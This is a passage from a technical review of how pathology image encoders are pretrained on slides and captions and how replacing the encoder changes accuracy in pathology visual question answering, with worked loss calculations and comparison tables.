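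Balezo and colleagues had favourable conditions for adapting an encoder, because each training image was centred on one cell and its label described that cell. A pathology VQA system gets much weaker guidance during training. A "yes" answer to a question about a whole figure doesn't identify the cells that made it correct, and many questions in PathVQA have nothing to do with cells.

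## How image encoders are pretrained on pathology slides and captions

Labels for individual cells are expensive because a pathologist has to supply them, but unlabelled slides are plentiful. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public American archive, has about 29,000 from 32 types of cancer. Pathology encoders learn either from slides like these, without text, or from captioned images. Most tests of both kinds of encoder again involve classifying images or outlining structures, so they give only indirect evidence about VQA.

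### Learning from slides alone

Most recent image-only encoders use DINOv2, a self-supervised method that Meta developed for photographs. One of the best known is UNI, which Chen, Ding and colleagues pretrained on 100,426 H&E slides (*Towards a General-Purpose Foundation Model for Computational Pathology*, 2024). Software found the tissue on each slide and cut it into square patches 256 pixels wide at 20×. An earlier version of the paper, *A General-Purpose Self-Supervised Model for Computational Pathology* (2023), reports that the team sampled about 800 patches per slide, or 75.8 million in all. They added 24.3 million patches of 512 pixels for the last tenth of training.

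The next steps are easiest to follow in OpenMidnight, an encoder with fully public training code. *OpenMidnight* (Grandhi, Chihoub and colleagues, 2026) takes two large crops and eight small ones from each patch and varies their colours. Two copies of the same vision transformer, called the teacher and the student, process the crops. The teacher receives only the large crops, with nothing hidden, while the student receives all ten, with parts of the large ones hidden.

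Each network then compares the crop with 131,072 prototypes, which are unnamed categories that take shape during training, and outputs a probability for each. If *tₖ* is the teacher's probability for prototype *k* and *sₖ* is the student's, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is:

L = −Σₖ tₖ log sₖ

Suppose there were only two prototypes and the teacher's probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1. Using natural logarithms, a student that outputs 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, while one that matches the teacher's probabilities has the minimum loss of 0.33. To match them from a small crop, the student has to infer what kind of tissue the larger crop contains.

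A second loss, taken from an earlier method called iBOT, applies the same formula to the hidden parts. Each hidden part is one of the transformer's 14-pixel squares, about the size of a nucleus at 20×. Only the teacher receives the square, so the student must infer its content from the surrounding tissue.

Training changes the student's weights directly. The teacher's weights θₜ only drift towards the student's weights θₛ after each step:

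θₜ ← m θₜ + (1 − m) θₛ

In OpenMidnight, *m* rises from 0.994 to 1 over training, so each step at first moves the teacher 0.6% of the way to the student. This makes the teacher a running average of the student's past versions. Developers usually keep the teacher rather than the student, as *PathOrchestra* (2025) did for another pathology encoder.

The two networks could also agree perfectly by giving every image the same output, which would be useless. DINOv2 prevents this by adjusting the teacher's outputs so that no prototype dominates, and by adding a loss term that spreads the features of different images apart. Karasikov, van Doorn and colleagues (2025), in *Training state-of-the-art pathology foundation models with orders of magnitude less data*, could not get training with the standard term to converge on tissue until they filtered out uninformative patches, such as those that are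 mostly fat. Replacing the term and varying the stain colours then raised their average score from 0.704 to 0.753. Grandhi and colleagues used the same replacement, but at first with the wrong sign, which pulled features together. Correcting the sign changed their average by only 0.0015. Perhaps the standard term does harm on tissue and the replacement mostly avoids that harm.

CTransPath and Phikon are older than UNI and were trained differently. In *Transformer-based unsupervised contrastive learning for histopathological image classification*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained CTransPath with a form of contrastive learning. Ordinary contrastive learning treats every other image in the batch as different, even if two patches show normal liver tissue from two patients. According to the review *Foundation Models in Cancer Pathology*, CTransPath's training also searches for patches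 with related content and treats them as matches. Phikon (2023) uses iBOT, so its training includes the hidden squares but not DINOv2's later refinements.

CTransPath and Phikon were both pretrained on TCGA, which is also the source of many test sets. An encoder pretrained on the test images can get an inflated score even if its pretraining didn't use their labels. Chen and colleagues therefore kept TCGA out of UNI's pretraining and used slides from two Boston hospitals and from GTEx, a collection of non-cancerous autopsy tissue.

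### Matching pictures with captions

Image-caption training needs two encoders. For each picture *i* in a batch of *N* pairs, the image encoder produces a vector *uᵢ*, and for each caption *j* the text encoder produces a vector *vⱼ*. Software scales all the vectors to length one. The similarity *sᵢⱼ* is the dot product of *uᵢ* and *vⱼ*, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Training raises the similarity of each picture to its own caption and lowers its similarity to the other captions in the batch. The usual loss is InfoNCE, which has one term for each picture and one for each caption:

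ℓ(image i) = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

ℓ(caption i) = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ]

L = (1/2N) Σᵢ [ ℓ(image i) + ℓ(caption i) ]

The temperature τ is positive, and a smaller τ amplifies small differences in similarity. The fraction in the image term is the probability of choosing the right caption for picture *i* from all those in the batch. The caption term likewise uses the probability of choosing the right picture for caption *i*.

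Take a batch of two pairs. Picture 1 shows a granuloma (a cluster of immune cells) and picture 2 a gland-forming cancer, and each has a caption naming its subject. Let τ be 0.1 and the similarities be:

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Picture 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Dividing by τ gives 3 and 1 in the top row and 2 and 2.5 in the bottom row. The four terms are:

ℓ(image 1) = −log [ e³ / (e³ + e¹) ] = 0.127

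ℓ(image 2) = −log [ e²·⁵ / (e² + e²·⁵) ] = 0.474

ℓ(caption 1) = −log [ e³ / (e³ + e²) ] = 0.313

ℓ(caption 2) = −log [ e²·⁵ / (e¹ + e²·⁵) ] = 0.201

L = (0.127 + 0.474 + 0.313 + 0.201) / 4 = 0.279

If the encoders could not tell the pairs apart, all four similarities would be equal and the loss would be log 2, or 0.693. Picture 2 contributes the largest term to the loss because the granuloma caption fits it almost as well as its own caption does. The next training step will mainly push picture 2 and the granuloma caption apart.

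If both pictures showed granulomas, caption 1 would describe picture 2 well, but training would still push them apart. The encoder also only has to tell apart the captions in the batch, so if one is about kidney and the other about skin, it can match them to their pictures by recognising the organ, without learning how the nuclei look. Larger batches help because they are more likely to contain two kidney images, but they also contain more captions wrongly treated as mismatches.

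In *A visual-language foundation model for computational pathology*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained CONCH with CoCa, which adds a captioning loss to the contrastive loss. A decoder has to generate the caption from the image features one token at a time, so a detail in the caption affects the loss even if no other caption in the batch differs on it.

An encoder trained on captions can classify a picture without any labelled examples. A user writes a sentence for each possible diagnosis, and the program picks the sentence whose vector is most similar to the picture's. *Visual Language Pretrained Multiple Instance Zero Shot Transfer for Histopathology Images* (2023) extended this to whole slides. UNI can't do this because its features aren't linked to words.

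### Where the captions come from

Hospitals rarely write captions for patches, so researchers have gathered them wherever pathologists describe pictures. Chanda, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A new era in computational pathology*, trace the main collections:

- PLIP learned from OpenPath, which has 208,414 pairs. Of these, 116,504 came from posts on Twitter, 59,869 from replies to posts, and 32,041 from LAION, a huge set of pictures and text from the web. PLIP is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, OpenAI's general image-caption model, so its weights had already learned from everyday pictures.
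- Quilt-1M is built around 4,504 teaching videos on YouTube, 1,087 hours in all. Speech recognition software transcribed the narration, and a language model helped to clean it up and extract the medical text. This gave 437,878 images with 802,144 pieces of text. Adding OpenPath, LAION and research articles brought the total to about a million pairs. Quilt-Net is the CLIP-style model trained on it.
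- CONCH's captions came from research articles, educational notes and internal hospital material. Software detected the separate panels of each figure and matched them with the text. Chanda and colleagues count 1.79 million pairs, while *DaX* lists 1.17 million pairs of human pathology, so the larger figure probably includes animal tissue.

The table lists these three alongside the image-only encoders. CONCH's image encoder was also trained with iBOT on 21,442 slides before its training on captions began.

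| Encoder | Image network | Weights (millions) | Training method | Pathology data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTransPath | Convolutional layers and Swin transformer | 28 | Contrastive, images only | 15.6 million patches |
| Phikon | Vision transformer, 16-pixel squares | 86 | iBOT | 43.4 million patches |
| UNI | Vision transformer, 16-pixel squares | 304 | DINOv2 | 100.1 million patches |
| PLIP | Vision transformer, 32-pixel squares | 87 | Contrastive, with captions | 208,414 pairs |
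| Quilt-Net | Vision transformer, base size | about 86 | Contrastive, with captions | about 1 million pairs |
| CONCH | Vision transformer, 16-pixel squares | 90 | iBOT, then CoCa | 1.17 million pairs |

Chanda and colleagues warn that automatic collection makes noise inevitable. A reply on Twitter, for example, may propose a different diagnosis or just congratulate the person who posted the case. In a video, a lecturer may still be describing the previous field of view after the image has changed, and speech recognition may garble the rare terms that matter most.

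Cleaning the text doesn't fix the separate problem of how images are selected. Textbook writers and teachers choose pictures that show a finding clearly, whereas routine slides have folds, blurred areas, borderline changes and a great deal of normal tissue. Captions also seldom list what is absent, so training on them includes few statements such as "there is no granuloma here", yet half of PathVQA's yes/no questions have the answer "no".

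Some captions describe things that aren't visible in the image, because a diagnosis may rest on a genetic test, another stain, the patient's history or the rest of the slide. If a caption names a mutation, training moves the image's embedding closer to the caption's, whether or not the tissue shows any sign of the mutation. The encoder may learn a visual feature that really correlates with the mutation, but it may also learn an incidental feature of the dataset, such as the shade of pink in one laboratory's stains.

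A newer collection, PathGen-1.6M, avoids some of these problems by starting with patches from TCGA slides and having general and pathology models write the captions. The tissue is less hand-picked, but the captions can't be better than the models that wrote them. The project also drew on OpenPath and Quilt-1M.

PathMMU, a set of 33,428 pathology questions, takes some of its material from OpenPath and Quilt-1M. PLIP or Quilt-Net may therefore have trained on some of the images in PathMMU, paired with descriptions. A good score on those images would be weak evidence that the model can interpret new ones.

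### Changing the images and keeping the architecture

Kang and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 pretrained on photographs with one pretrained on slides using the same contrastive method, and the one pretrained on slides did better on most tasks. Two newer experiments were similar but used a vision transformer with 1.1 billion weights, more than forty times as many as a ResNet-50.

Karasikov and colleagues started from Meta's DINOv2 model, which *DaX* lists as pretrained on 142 million everyday images. They trained it further on about 12,000 TCGA slides, then froze both the original and the further-trained model and tested them on 13 tasks. The table gives some of the results, mostly as balanced accuracies. The gene-expression score is a correlation, and the average also includes two tasks scored on how well a model outlines nuclei.

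| Task | Photographs only | Photographs, then slides |
|---|---|---|
| BACH (breast tissue, four classes) | 0.724 | 0.907 |
| PatchCamelyon (cancer in lymph node patches) | 0.881 | 0.931 |
| Gleason (prostate cancer patterns) | 0.740 | 0.790 |
| CRC (colorectal tissue types) | 0.943 | 0.967 |
| MHIST (colorectal polyps, two classes) | 0.855 | 0.815 |
| Camelyon16 (cancer in whole lymph node slides) | 0.500 | 0.869 |
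| Gene expression | 0.351 | 0.412 |
| Average of all 13 tasks | 0.674 | 0.763 |

The Camelyon16 result is somewhat suspect, because a classifier that gives every slide the same label also gets a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.500. Chen and colleagues got 0.726 on this dataset with a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on photographs. Features learned from photographs can therefore help with this task, and the slide classifier probably failed to use them here. Without Camelyon16, the average gain falls from 8.9 points to 6.5.

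The second model in the table also had more training than the first, so its gain combines the effects of extra training and tissue. Grandhi and colleagues added the missing comparison. They trained the same architecture on TCGA patches twice, once from Meta's weights and once from random weights, and measured the average score on ten patch-level tasks:

- Random weights, before any training: 0.37
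- Photographs only: 0.74
- Slides only: 0.78
- Photographs, then slides: 0.80

Karasikov and colleagues' results on the same ten tasks also average 0.74 before slide training and 0.80 after it. This agreement is reassuring because the two teams trained their models separately.

The encoder trained only on slides beat the one trained only on photographs by four points. More data doesn't explain the gap, since the slide run drew on about 25 million patches and processed about 53 million counting repeats, while Meta used 142 million different images. The comparison is imperfect, though. Meta's training recipe differed in its details, and Grandhi and colleagues ran each condition once, did not tune the settings separately for the random start, and used the version with the wrong sign. Still, this is about as close as published work comes to changing only the images for a large modern encoder,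 and the advantage of tissue is real but modest. Starting from photographs did no harm, since the model trained on both came out slightly ahead.

*Computational Pathology at Health System Scale* (2023), which pretrained transformers on over 3 billion images from 423,000 slides, also found that pretraining on pathology images worked better than pretraining on photographs. The mix of tissue also matters. When Grandhi and colleagues left out breast slides, about a tenth of the total, the average score on breast-related tasks fell from 0.845 to 0.824, while averages on other tasks barely changed. *Domain-Specific Foundation Model Improves AI-Based Analysis of Neuropathology* (2025) used one architecture to compare sets of pathology pretraining data on 55 brain-tissue tasks. The average AUC was 0.697 with only immunohistochemical stains, 0.708 with only H&E brain slides, and 0.720 with H&E brain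 slides plus a little tissue from other organs.

On MHIST, by contrast, pretraining on photographs gave better results than pretraining on pathology slides, both in Kang and colleagues' experiment and in the table above. Grandhi and colleagues also tested 14 models on *THUNDER* (2025), a set of tests for pathology encoders. DINOv3-L, which has had no pathology training, got the highest MHIST score, 84.1%, while UNI's successor, UNI2-H, scored 78.3%.

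Magnification may be part of the reason. Karasikov and colleagues list MHIST at 1.25 micrometres per pixel, so a nucleus 7 micrometres wide spans fewer than six pixels. The classes must then depend mainly on the shapes of glands, and encoders trained on photographs seem to represent shape well. Unfamiliarity with low magnification can't be the whole explanation, because Karasikov and colleagues pretrained on even coarser views.

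### Old ResNet-50, new transformer

Many papers report much larger gains than four points, usually because they compare a new pathology encoder with an ImageNet ResNet-50. On 15 slide-level tasks, UNI averaged 77.4% and ResNet-50 51.0%. This difference of 26.4 points can't be attributed to pathology images alone, because almost everything else about the two encoders differs as well. Following common practice, Chen and colleagues cut the ResNet-50 off after its third block, which left 8.5 million weights. UNI has about 36 times as many. UNI is also a transformer trained by self-supervision on 100 million patches, whereas ResNet-50 is a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million labeled photographs.

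Kang and colleagues' results show how badly such a comparison can mislead, even when the architecture is the same:

| ResNet-50 pretraining | BACH accuracy (%) | Nucleus score |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, with labels | 80.8 | 33.5 |
| Photographs, contrastive | 71.7 | 39.1 |
| Slides, contrastive | 77.5 | 39.9 |

Of the 6.4-point improvement in the nucleus score between the first and last rows, 5.6 points came from the change of training method and 0.7 from the slides. On BACH, slides helped by nearly six points when the training method was the same, though comparing only the first and last rows would suggest that they do harm.

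Training method makes a large difference on slides too. *Pretext Matters* (2026) compared three self-supervised methods on five pathology tasks, and DINOv3's method was best on all of them. On prostate slides it reached an AUC of 87.0%, compared with 81.9% for a method that reconstructs hidden parts of the image. The third method, I-JEPA, did poorly throughout, even though its encoder was trained only on slides. Two pathologists judged that its features captured coarse contrasts, such as tissue against empty space, but missed fine cellular detail.

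Model size and the amount of training data have less regular effects. In Grandhi and colleagues' tests, the 1.1-billion-weight transformer averaged 0.816 and a version the size of CONCH's encoder averaged 0.789, but one the size of UNI did worse than both, at 0.778. Training on only a quarter of the slides lowered the score by just 0.008. Extra data helped more in Chen and colleagues' tests, where increasing the training set from 1 million to 16 million patches raised UNI's accuracy at telling 43 cancer types apart by 4.2 points, and increasing it to 100 million added another 3.7. Separating dozens of cancers, many of them rare, probably requires more varied tissue than most patch-level tasks do.

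These effects cannot simply be subtracted from the 26.4 points, because they come from different tasks and depend on one another. For instance, a large transformer may need a large dataset to benefit from its size. But UNI also beat CTransPath by 8.3 points on the same 15 tasks, and both learned from slides. So two encoders with "pathology pretraining" can differ by more than the whole effect of using slides instead of photographs in Grandhi and colleagues' experiment.

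### From recognising tissue to answering questions

Other things being equal, a better tissue classifier should be a better starting point for VQA, but the improvement might not carry over, for several reasons unrelated to language.

Classification tests usually use a single vector from the encoder for the whole patch, whereas a modern VQA system uses vectors for separate regions, because a question may be about one corner of the image. Outlining structures also depends on region vectors, and Grandhi and colleagues found that encoders rank differently on this task than on classification. H-Optimus-0, a large pathology encoder, beat Phikon's successor by 4.1 points at classification but trailed it by 2.7 at outlining. An encoder chosen for its classification score could therefore be the wrong one for questions about where something is or how many there are.

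The features also have to reach the language model in a usable form. In a classification test, researchers train a small classifier on labelled examples of the same categories they will test. A projector in a VQA system has a harder task, because it must turn the same features into input the language model can use for any question. Chen and colleagues left captioning and other language tasks outside the scope of UNI. According to Chanda and colleagues, the developers of PathChat, a pathology question-answering system built on UNI, first trained UNI further on CONCH's captions, then trained a projector, and then fine-tuned the system on examples of instructions and answers. PathChat's performance therefore reflects all of these stages as well as UNI's original features.

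Caption training might make the connection easier, and CONCH's captioning task is close to what a VQA system does. But CONCH's features aren't necessarily better for every question. Chanda and colleagues note that image-only encoders may still do better on some tasks because their training concentrates on visual detail. Training on a caption that names the diagnosis also doesn't teach an encoder to count mitotic figures or compare two regions.

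Finally, the images in the question set may not resemble the pretraining slides. UNI and Phikon were pretrained on H&E patches, and most of PathVQA's images aren't H&E tissue, so a gain on H&E questions might not show in the average score.

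## What changes when the image encoder of a question-answering system is replaced

The most direct way to test whether better tissue features lead to better answers is to swap different encoders into the same question-answering system. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2024) did this with nine encoders on PathVQA in *Towards A Generalizable Pathology Foundation Model via Unified Knowledge Distillation*.

One of the nine encoders was Ma and colleagues' own, the Generalizable Pathology Foundation Model (GPFM). It is a vision transformer the size of UNI, pretrained on 190 million patches from 72,280 public slides. Its training combined a DINOv2-style method with knowledge distillation, in which a new model learns to reproduce the outputs of existing ones, in this case the patch features produced by UNI, Phikon and CONCH. Ma and colleagues tested it on 72 tasks, only two of which were question answering.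 GPFM had an average rank of 1.6 among the nine encoders, and UNI was next with 3.7.

### Nine encoders on PathVQA

The question-answering system was MUMC, which *Masked Vision and Language Pre-training with Unimodal and Multimodal Contrastive Losses* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced for medical images. Its text encoder is the first six layers of BERT, a pretrained language model. BERT's last six layers, with added attention to the image features, combine the text and image features. A six-layer decoder then generates an answer, and the program returns the entry most similar to it from a list of candidates.

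Ma and colleagues froze each image encoder and trained the rest of the system on 16,400 questions. They tested it on 6,560 others, about half of them yes/no questions.

| Image encoder | Weights (millions) | Pretraining data | Open-ended (%) | Yes/no (%) | Overall (%) | Overall gain over ResNet-50 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 86 | Pathology images and captions | 37.08 | 88.51 | 62.84 | 5.52 |
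| GPFM | 307 | Slides, plus three teachers | 34.26 | 88.41 | 61.39 | 4.07 |
| UNI | 307 | Slides | 33.85 | 88.69 | 61.28 | 3.96 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 1,100 | Slides | 33.46 | 88.35 | 60.91 | 3.59 |
| CHIEF | 28 | Slides, with some text | 32.11 | 88.36 | 60.23 | 2.91 |
| PLIP | 86 | Pathology images and captions | 30.83 | 88.02 | 59.42 | 2.10 |
| CTransPath | 28 | Slides | 31.11 | 87.51 | 59.35 | 2.03 |
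| Phikon | 86 | Slides | 30.78 | 87.20 | 58.97 | 1.65 |
| ResNet-50 | 25 | Labelled photographs | 28.17 | 86.52 | 57.32 | – |

Every pathology encoder scored slightly higher than the one trained on photographs. UNI led it by 4.0 points, compared with a 26.4-point lead over a similar ResNet-50 in Chen and colleagues' slide classification tests. The two kinds of score aren't strictly comparable, but UNI's advantage was much smaller in answering these questions than in recognising tissue.

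Replacing ResNet-50 with CONCH mostly helps with open-ended questions. The system got about 290 more of these right, but only about 65 more of the yes/no questions. Yes/no scores were between 86.5% and 88.7% with all the encoders, so the choice of encoder hardly matters for these questions, which make up half of the test.

### What the comparison isolates

The text encoder, fusion module and decoder have the same design throughout, so the differences in the table must come from the image encoders or from chance. This makes the comparison much better than one between scores from different papers. But the differences may not come from pretraining on tissue, because the other eight encoders also differ from ResNet-50 in architecture and training method, and often in size, as in the classification tests. CTransPath and CHIEF, the closest to ResNet-50 in size, gain only 2.0 and 2.9 points, and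 those gains may partly reflect architecture and training method. The table includes no modern transformer with self-supervised training on everyday photographs, such as Meta's DINOv2, so the 5.5-point gain is best read as the benefit of replacing an old general encoder with a good new pathology encoder.

The pathology encoders also differ greatly from one another. CONCH scores 3.9 points higher than Phikon, a gap more than twice Phikon's lead over ResNet-50. Size can't explain this gap, because CONCH and Phikon are both vision transformers with 86 million weights and 16-pixel patches. Size doesn't predict the ranking in general either, since CONCH beat Prov-GigaPath, which has about thirteen times as many weights.

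Ma and colleagues attribute CONCH's result to its training on more than a million image-caption pairs. This is plausible, because captions link visual features to words like those in the answers. But PLIP was also trained on captions, and it did no better than CTransPath. PLIP was trained on far fewer pairs and uses coarser patches, so captions may help only when there are enough of them and the encoder can represent the detail they describe.

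Another possible reason is that CONCH's training pictures look more like PathVQA's, since both came largely from publications and teaching material. Encoders trained only on slides have had little exposure to such pictures. Some PathVQA images might also be among CONCH's training pictures, and the comparison includes no check for this. An encoder already trained on a test image and its caption would have an advantage that it wouldn't have on a new patient's slide.

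Ma and colleagues also conclude that distillation transferred to GPFM what CONCH had learned from captions. The evidence for this is weak. GPFM has the same number of weights as UNI and scores 0.11 points higher on PathVQA, a difference of about seven questions. Ma and colleagues trained a version of GPFM without the teachers, but they compared the two versions only on tissue classification. They also chose CONCH as a teacher because it had done best at question answering, so GPFM's VQA score isn't a fully independent test of the method.

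### How certain the ranking is

Ma and colleagues give an interval for each score, extending about one point either side of the overall figure. Among the pathology encoders, only Phikon's interval overlaps that of the ResNet-50 baseline, so most of them seem to be better than the baseline. The interval for CONCH, the highest-scoring encoder, runs from 61.84% to 63.81% and overlaps slightly with those of GPFM, UNI and Prov-GigaPath. On yes/no questions alone, UNI is the only encoder whose interval lies wholly above ResNet-50's, by 0.03 points.

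The intervals are as wide as 95% intervals would be if the questions were independent. But PathVQA has an average of 6.6 questions per picture, and a system that misreads a picture may get several of them wrong, so the true uncertainty is larger. The intervals also leave out the variation from retraining the same system with a different random start. However, all the encoders were tested on the same questions, so a paired comparison, which counts the questions that one encoder got right and another got wrong, might separate them better. CONCH's first place is probable but not certain, and the order of the next three could easily be due to chance.

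### Whole-slide questions

Ma and colleagues repeated the swap on WSI-VQA, a set of 8,671 questions about 977 whole-slide images of breast cancer. They used an existing whole-slide system and changed only the image features. The multiple-choice part of the test has 390 questions, and always choosing option A would get 38.7% of them right.

| Image encoder | Multiple-choice accuracy (%) | ROUGE-L |
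|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 53.6 | 0.450 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 52.6 | 0.470 |
| GPFM | 50.3 | 0.470 |
| CHIEF | 49.7 | 0.474 |
| CONCH | 48.7 | 0.456 |
| UNI | 48.2 | 0.458 |
| ResNet-50 | 48.2 | 0.456 |
| PLIP | 47.4 | 0.457 |
| CTransPath | 46.2 | 0.459 |

ROUGE-L measures how closely an answer's wording follows the reference, with a maximum of 1. The baseline scores 0.456, which ties with CONCH and beats Phikon. The baseline's multiple-choice accuracy equals UNI's and is higher than that of two other pathology encoders. Phikon has the highest accuracy, although it is the weakest pathology encoder on PathVQA.

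With 390 test questions, each accuracy has a margin of error of about five points either way, so even Phikon's 5.4-point lead over ResNet-50 could be chance. The questions also come from only 86 slides. WSI-VQA's slides come from TCGA, which was also in the pretraining data of GPFM, Phikon and CTransPath. Phikon may therefore have come first partly because it was pretrained on the test slides, although CTransPath had the same possible advantage and came last.

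A larger comparison found even less difference between encoders. Kim and Jeong (2026), in *LaGuadia*, put seven existing encoders and a small one of their own into the same whole-slide system. They tested each version on about 21,500 questions about breast, stomach and thyroid cancer, holding out each part of the data in turn. The overall score, which averages two measures of wording and one of factual consistency, ranged from 0.4087 to 0.4184. UNI scored 0.4150 and GPFM 0.4176.

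The same encoders' scores differed more in slide classification and survival prediction, where MUSK, a pathology encoder trained on images and text, scored 0.566 and UNI scored 0.617. In question answering, MUSK scored slightly higher than UNI. An encoder's ranking in classification therefore does little to predict how well it will do in this system.

Kim and Jeong's main comparison has no encoder trained only on photographs, but a smaller experiment on the thyroid questions seems to include one. Their own encoder started from DINOv3, and they report scores for a baseline without distillation from pathology models. This baseline appears to be plain DINOv3. If so, training on photographs was enough to match the pathology encoders, since the baseline's three scores average 0.368, compared with 0.362 for UNI and 0.366 for GPFM. The questions may need little of the detail in which these encoders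 differ, or the scores may mostly reward standard phrasing, which the answering component can learn with any encoder.

*LoC-Path* (2025) gives more support for replacing the encoder. Its whole-slide system normally uses CONCH, and switching to a newer version of CONCH improved the answers more than doubling the language model from 7 to 14 billion weights did. A DINOv2 encoder that had not been trained to match images with text made the answers worse overall. *LoC-Path* takes this as evidence that an encoder must be trained on images and text together to connect well to a language model. However, the encoders differ in more than whether they were trained with text. In Kim and Jeong's tests, MedSigLIP, a medical encoder trained on images and text, did worse than UNI, which was trained on images alone.

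### A general encoder and its medical version

PubMedCLIP offers a cleaner test of medical pretraining, but in radiology. In *Does CLIP Benefit Visual Question Answering in the Medical Domain*, Eslami, de Melo and Meinel (2021) created it by fine-tuning CLIP, a general model, on about 80,000 images and captions from medical articles. The images were X-rays, MRI scans, ultrasound and similar scans. Because PubMedCLIP was made from CLIP, the two models have the same architecture and size.

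Eslami and colleagues put both into two existing question-answering systems, MEVF and QCR, and tried three image networks in each. They ran every experiment ten times and averaged the results. The test sets, VQA-RAD and SLAKE, consist mainly of radiology questions.

| System | Image network | VQA-RAD, CLIP (%) | VQA-RAD, PubMedCLIP (%) | SLAKE, CLIP (%) | SLAKE, PubMedCLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
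| MEVF | Vision transformer | 65.4 | 65.5 | 77.7 | 78.0 |
| MEVF | ResNet-50 | 65.4 | 66.5 | 77.2 | 77.6 |
| MEVF | Larger ResNet | 64.8 | 65.6 | 77.2 | 77.6 |
| QCR | Vision transformer | 70.7 | 71.1 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| QCR | ResNet-50 | 71.3 | 72.1 | 79.7 | 79.3 |
| QCR | Larger ResNet | 71.3 | 71.8 | 78.7 | 79.1 |

PubMedCLIP did better than ordinary CLIP in eleven of the twelve comparisons, but its average advantage was less than half a point. The abstract reports a much larger improvement of up to 3% because it compares PubMedCLIP with the encoder that MEVF and QCR originally used. That small encoder was trained to recognise abnormalities in medical images of the brain, chest and abdomen. Replacing it with ordinary CLIP, which was trained on a huge collection of web pictures, raised accuracy by 2.3 points on average. So the general model beat the small medical encoder, and further medical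 training added a little. The same may not hold for tissue images, which probably differ more from everyday photographs than X-rays do.

Another weakness of the VQA-RAD results, which Eslami and colleagues point out, is that all the test images also appear in the training set, with different questions. On SLAKE, where the test images are new to the model, the average gain from medical training was 0.3 points, compared with 0.6 on VQA-RAD.

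Pretraining the encoder on more medical data may improve results further. The encoder described in *BiomedCLIP* (2023), trained on 15 million image-text pairs from scientific articles, beat PubMedCLIP by about one point on one of the two radiology sets and six on the other. LLaVA-Med exists in versions with different encoders, which allows a small test of BiomedCLIP on PathVQA. *Advancing High Resolution Vision-Language Models in Biomedicine* (2024) lists fine-tuned scores for LLaVA-Med with a 7-billion-parameter language model. Open-ended questions are scored by recall, the share of words in the reference answer that appear in the reply. Replacing CLIP with BiomedCLIP raised recall from 37.6% to 39.6% but lowered yes/no accuracy from 91.5% to 91.1%.

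The two-point gain in recall is suggestive, but other choices have effects of a similar size. In *LLaVA-Med* (2023), starting training from a different general model raised recall on the same questions from 38.0% to 38.9%.

In *PA-LLaVA*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced CLIP with a pathology encoder they trained on 827,401 captioned images. Their system beat LLaVA-Med on both recall (42.2%) and yes/no accuracy (92.5%). But they also changed how the system handles large images, aligned the encoder with the language model using half a million pathology captions, and added training questions from another dataset. The comparison therefore can't show how much the encoder contributed.

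### Pretraining the whole system

Some experiments that researchers cite in favour of medical pretraining change more than the image encoder. The earliest on PathVQA is the 2021 follow-up by He and colleagues, who gave the image and text encoders the extra task of judging whether a question belonged to a picture. This raised the accuracy of a transformer-based system from 57.6% to 58.7%.

As with captions, some pairs labelled as mismatches actually fit, because a question about one picture may also suit another. He and colleagues therefore gave each pair *i* a weight *aᵢ* between 0 and 1 and trained the system on three linked levels:

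1. The encoders learn the matching task by minimising Σᵢ aᵢ ℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the loss on pair *i*. A pair with a weight near 0 has almost no influence.
2. The question-answering system learns from the training questions, with a penalty that keeps its encoders close to those from level 1. If *V* and *U* are its image and text encoder weights, and *W\** and *T\** are the level 1 weights, the total loss is L + γ₁‖V − W\*‖² + γ₂‖U − T\*‖². The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the strength of the penalty.
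3. The weights *aᵢ* change so as to reduce the finished system's errors on the validation questions.

Accuracy rose to 63.4% with all three levels. In a second system, based on bilinear attention, the matching task raised accuracy from 55.1% to 55.9%, and the full method raised it to 58.9%.

All the pairs for the matching task came from PathVQA's own training set, so the experiment doesn't test pretraining on outside medical data, which the team had proposed in 2020. The gain from matching alone, 1.1 points, is about the size of the sampling error on 6,761 test questions. The gain from the full method is too large to be sampling error, but part of it may come from the 6,279 validation questions, whose answers help to set the weights.

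M2I2 did use outside data. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Vision-Language Pretraining for Medial Visual Question Answering*, pretrained it on about 83,000 medical images with captions. The system had to reconstruct hidden parts of the images, fill in missing words in the captions and match images with captions, both by comparing their vectors and by giving a yes/no judgement. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned all of it on PathVQA, including the image encoder, and repeated the experiment with parts of the pretraining left out:

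| Version of M2I2 | Open-ended (%) | Yes/no (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caption pretraining | 26.8 | 87.4 | 57.2 |
| Without image reconstruction | 34.8 | 87.9 | 61.4 |
| Without vector matching | 36.1 | 88.0 | 62.1 |
| Full pretraining | 36.3 | 88.0 | 62.2 |

As in the encoder swap, nearly all of the five-point gain from medical pretraining is on open-ended questions. But the pretraining changed the image encoder, the text encoder and the fusion module together, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed. The baseline also had no caption pretraining, so pretraining on everyday images and captions might have given some of the same benefit. On VQA-RAD, which has only 315 radiology images, the gain was 16.6 points, so this kind of pretraining seems to matter most when there is little other training data.

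The same team's MUMC, whose design Ma and colleagues borrowed, scored 65.1% on PathVQA in its original form. That is 2.3 points more than Ma and colleagues got with CONCH, even though MUMC's own image encoder had learned from general medical captions, many of them for radiology images. The original system had the advantages of a text encoder and fusion module also trained on medical captions, an image encoder that could change during fine-tuning, and input images 384 pixels wide instead of 224. Freezing the encoder makes the comparison cleaner, but it probably understates what each encoder could achieve in a system trained as a whole.

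The training task also made a considerable difference in MUMC. With the same captions and architecture, Li and colleagues got 61.5% on PathVQA using only word-filling and yes/no matching, and 65.1% after adding two contrastive losses. This 3.6-point gain is nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst pathology encoders in Ma and colleagues' test.

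## General and medical text: word vectors, vocabulary and synonyms

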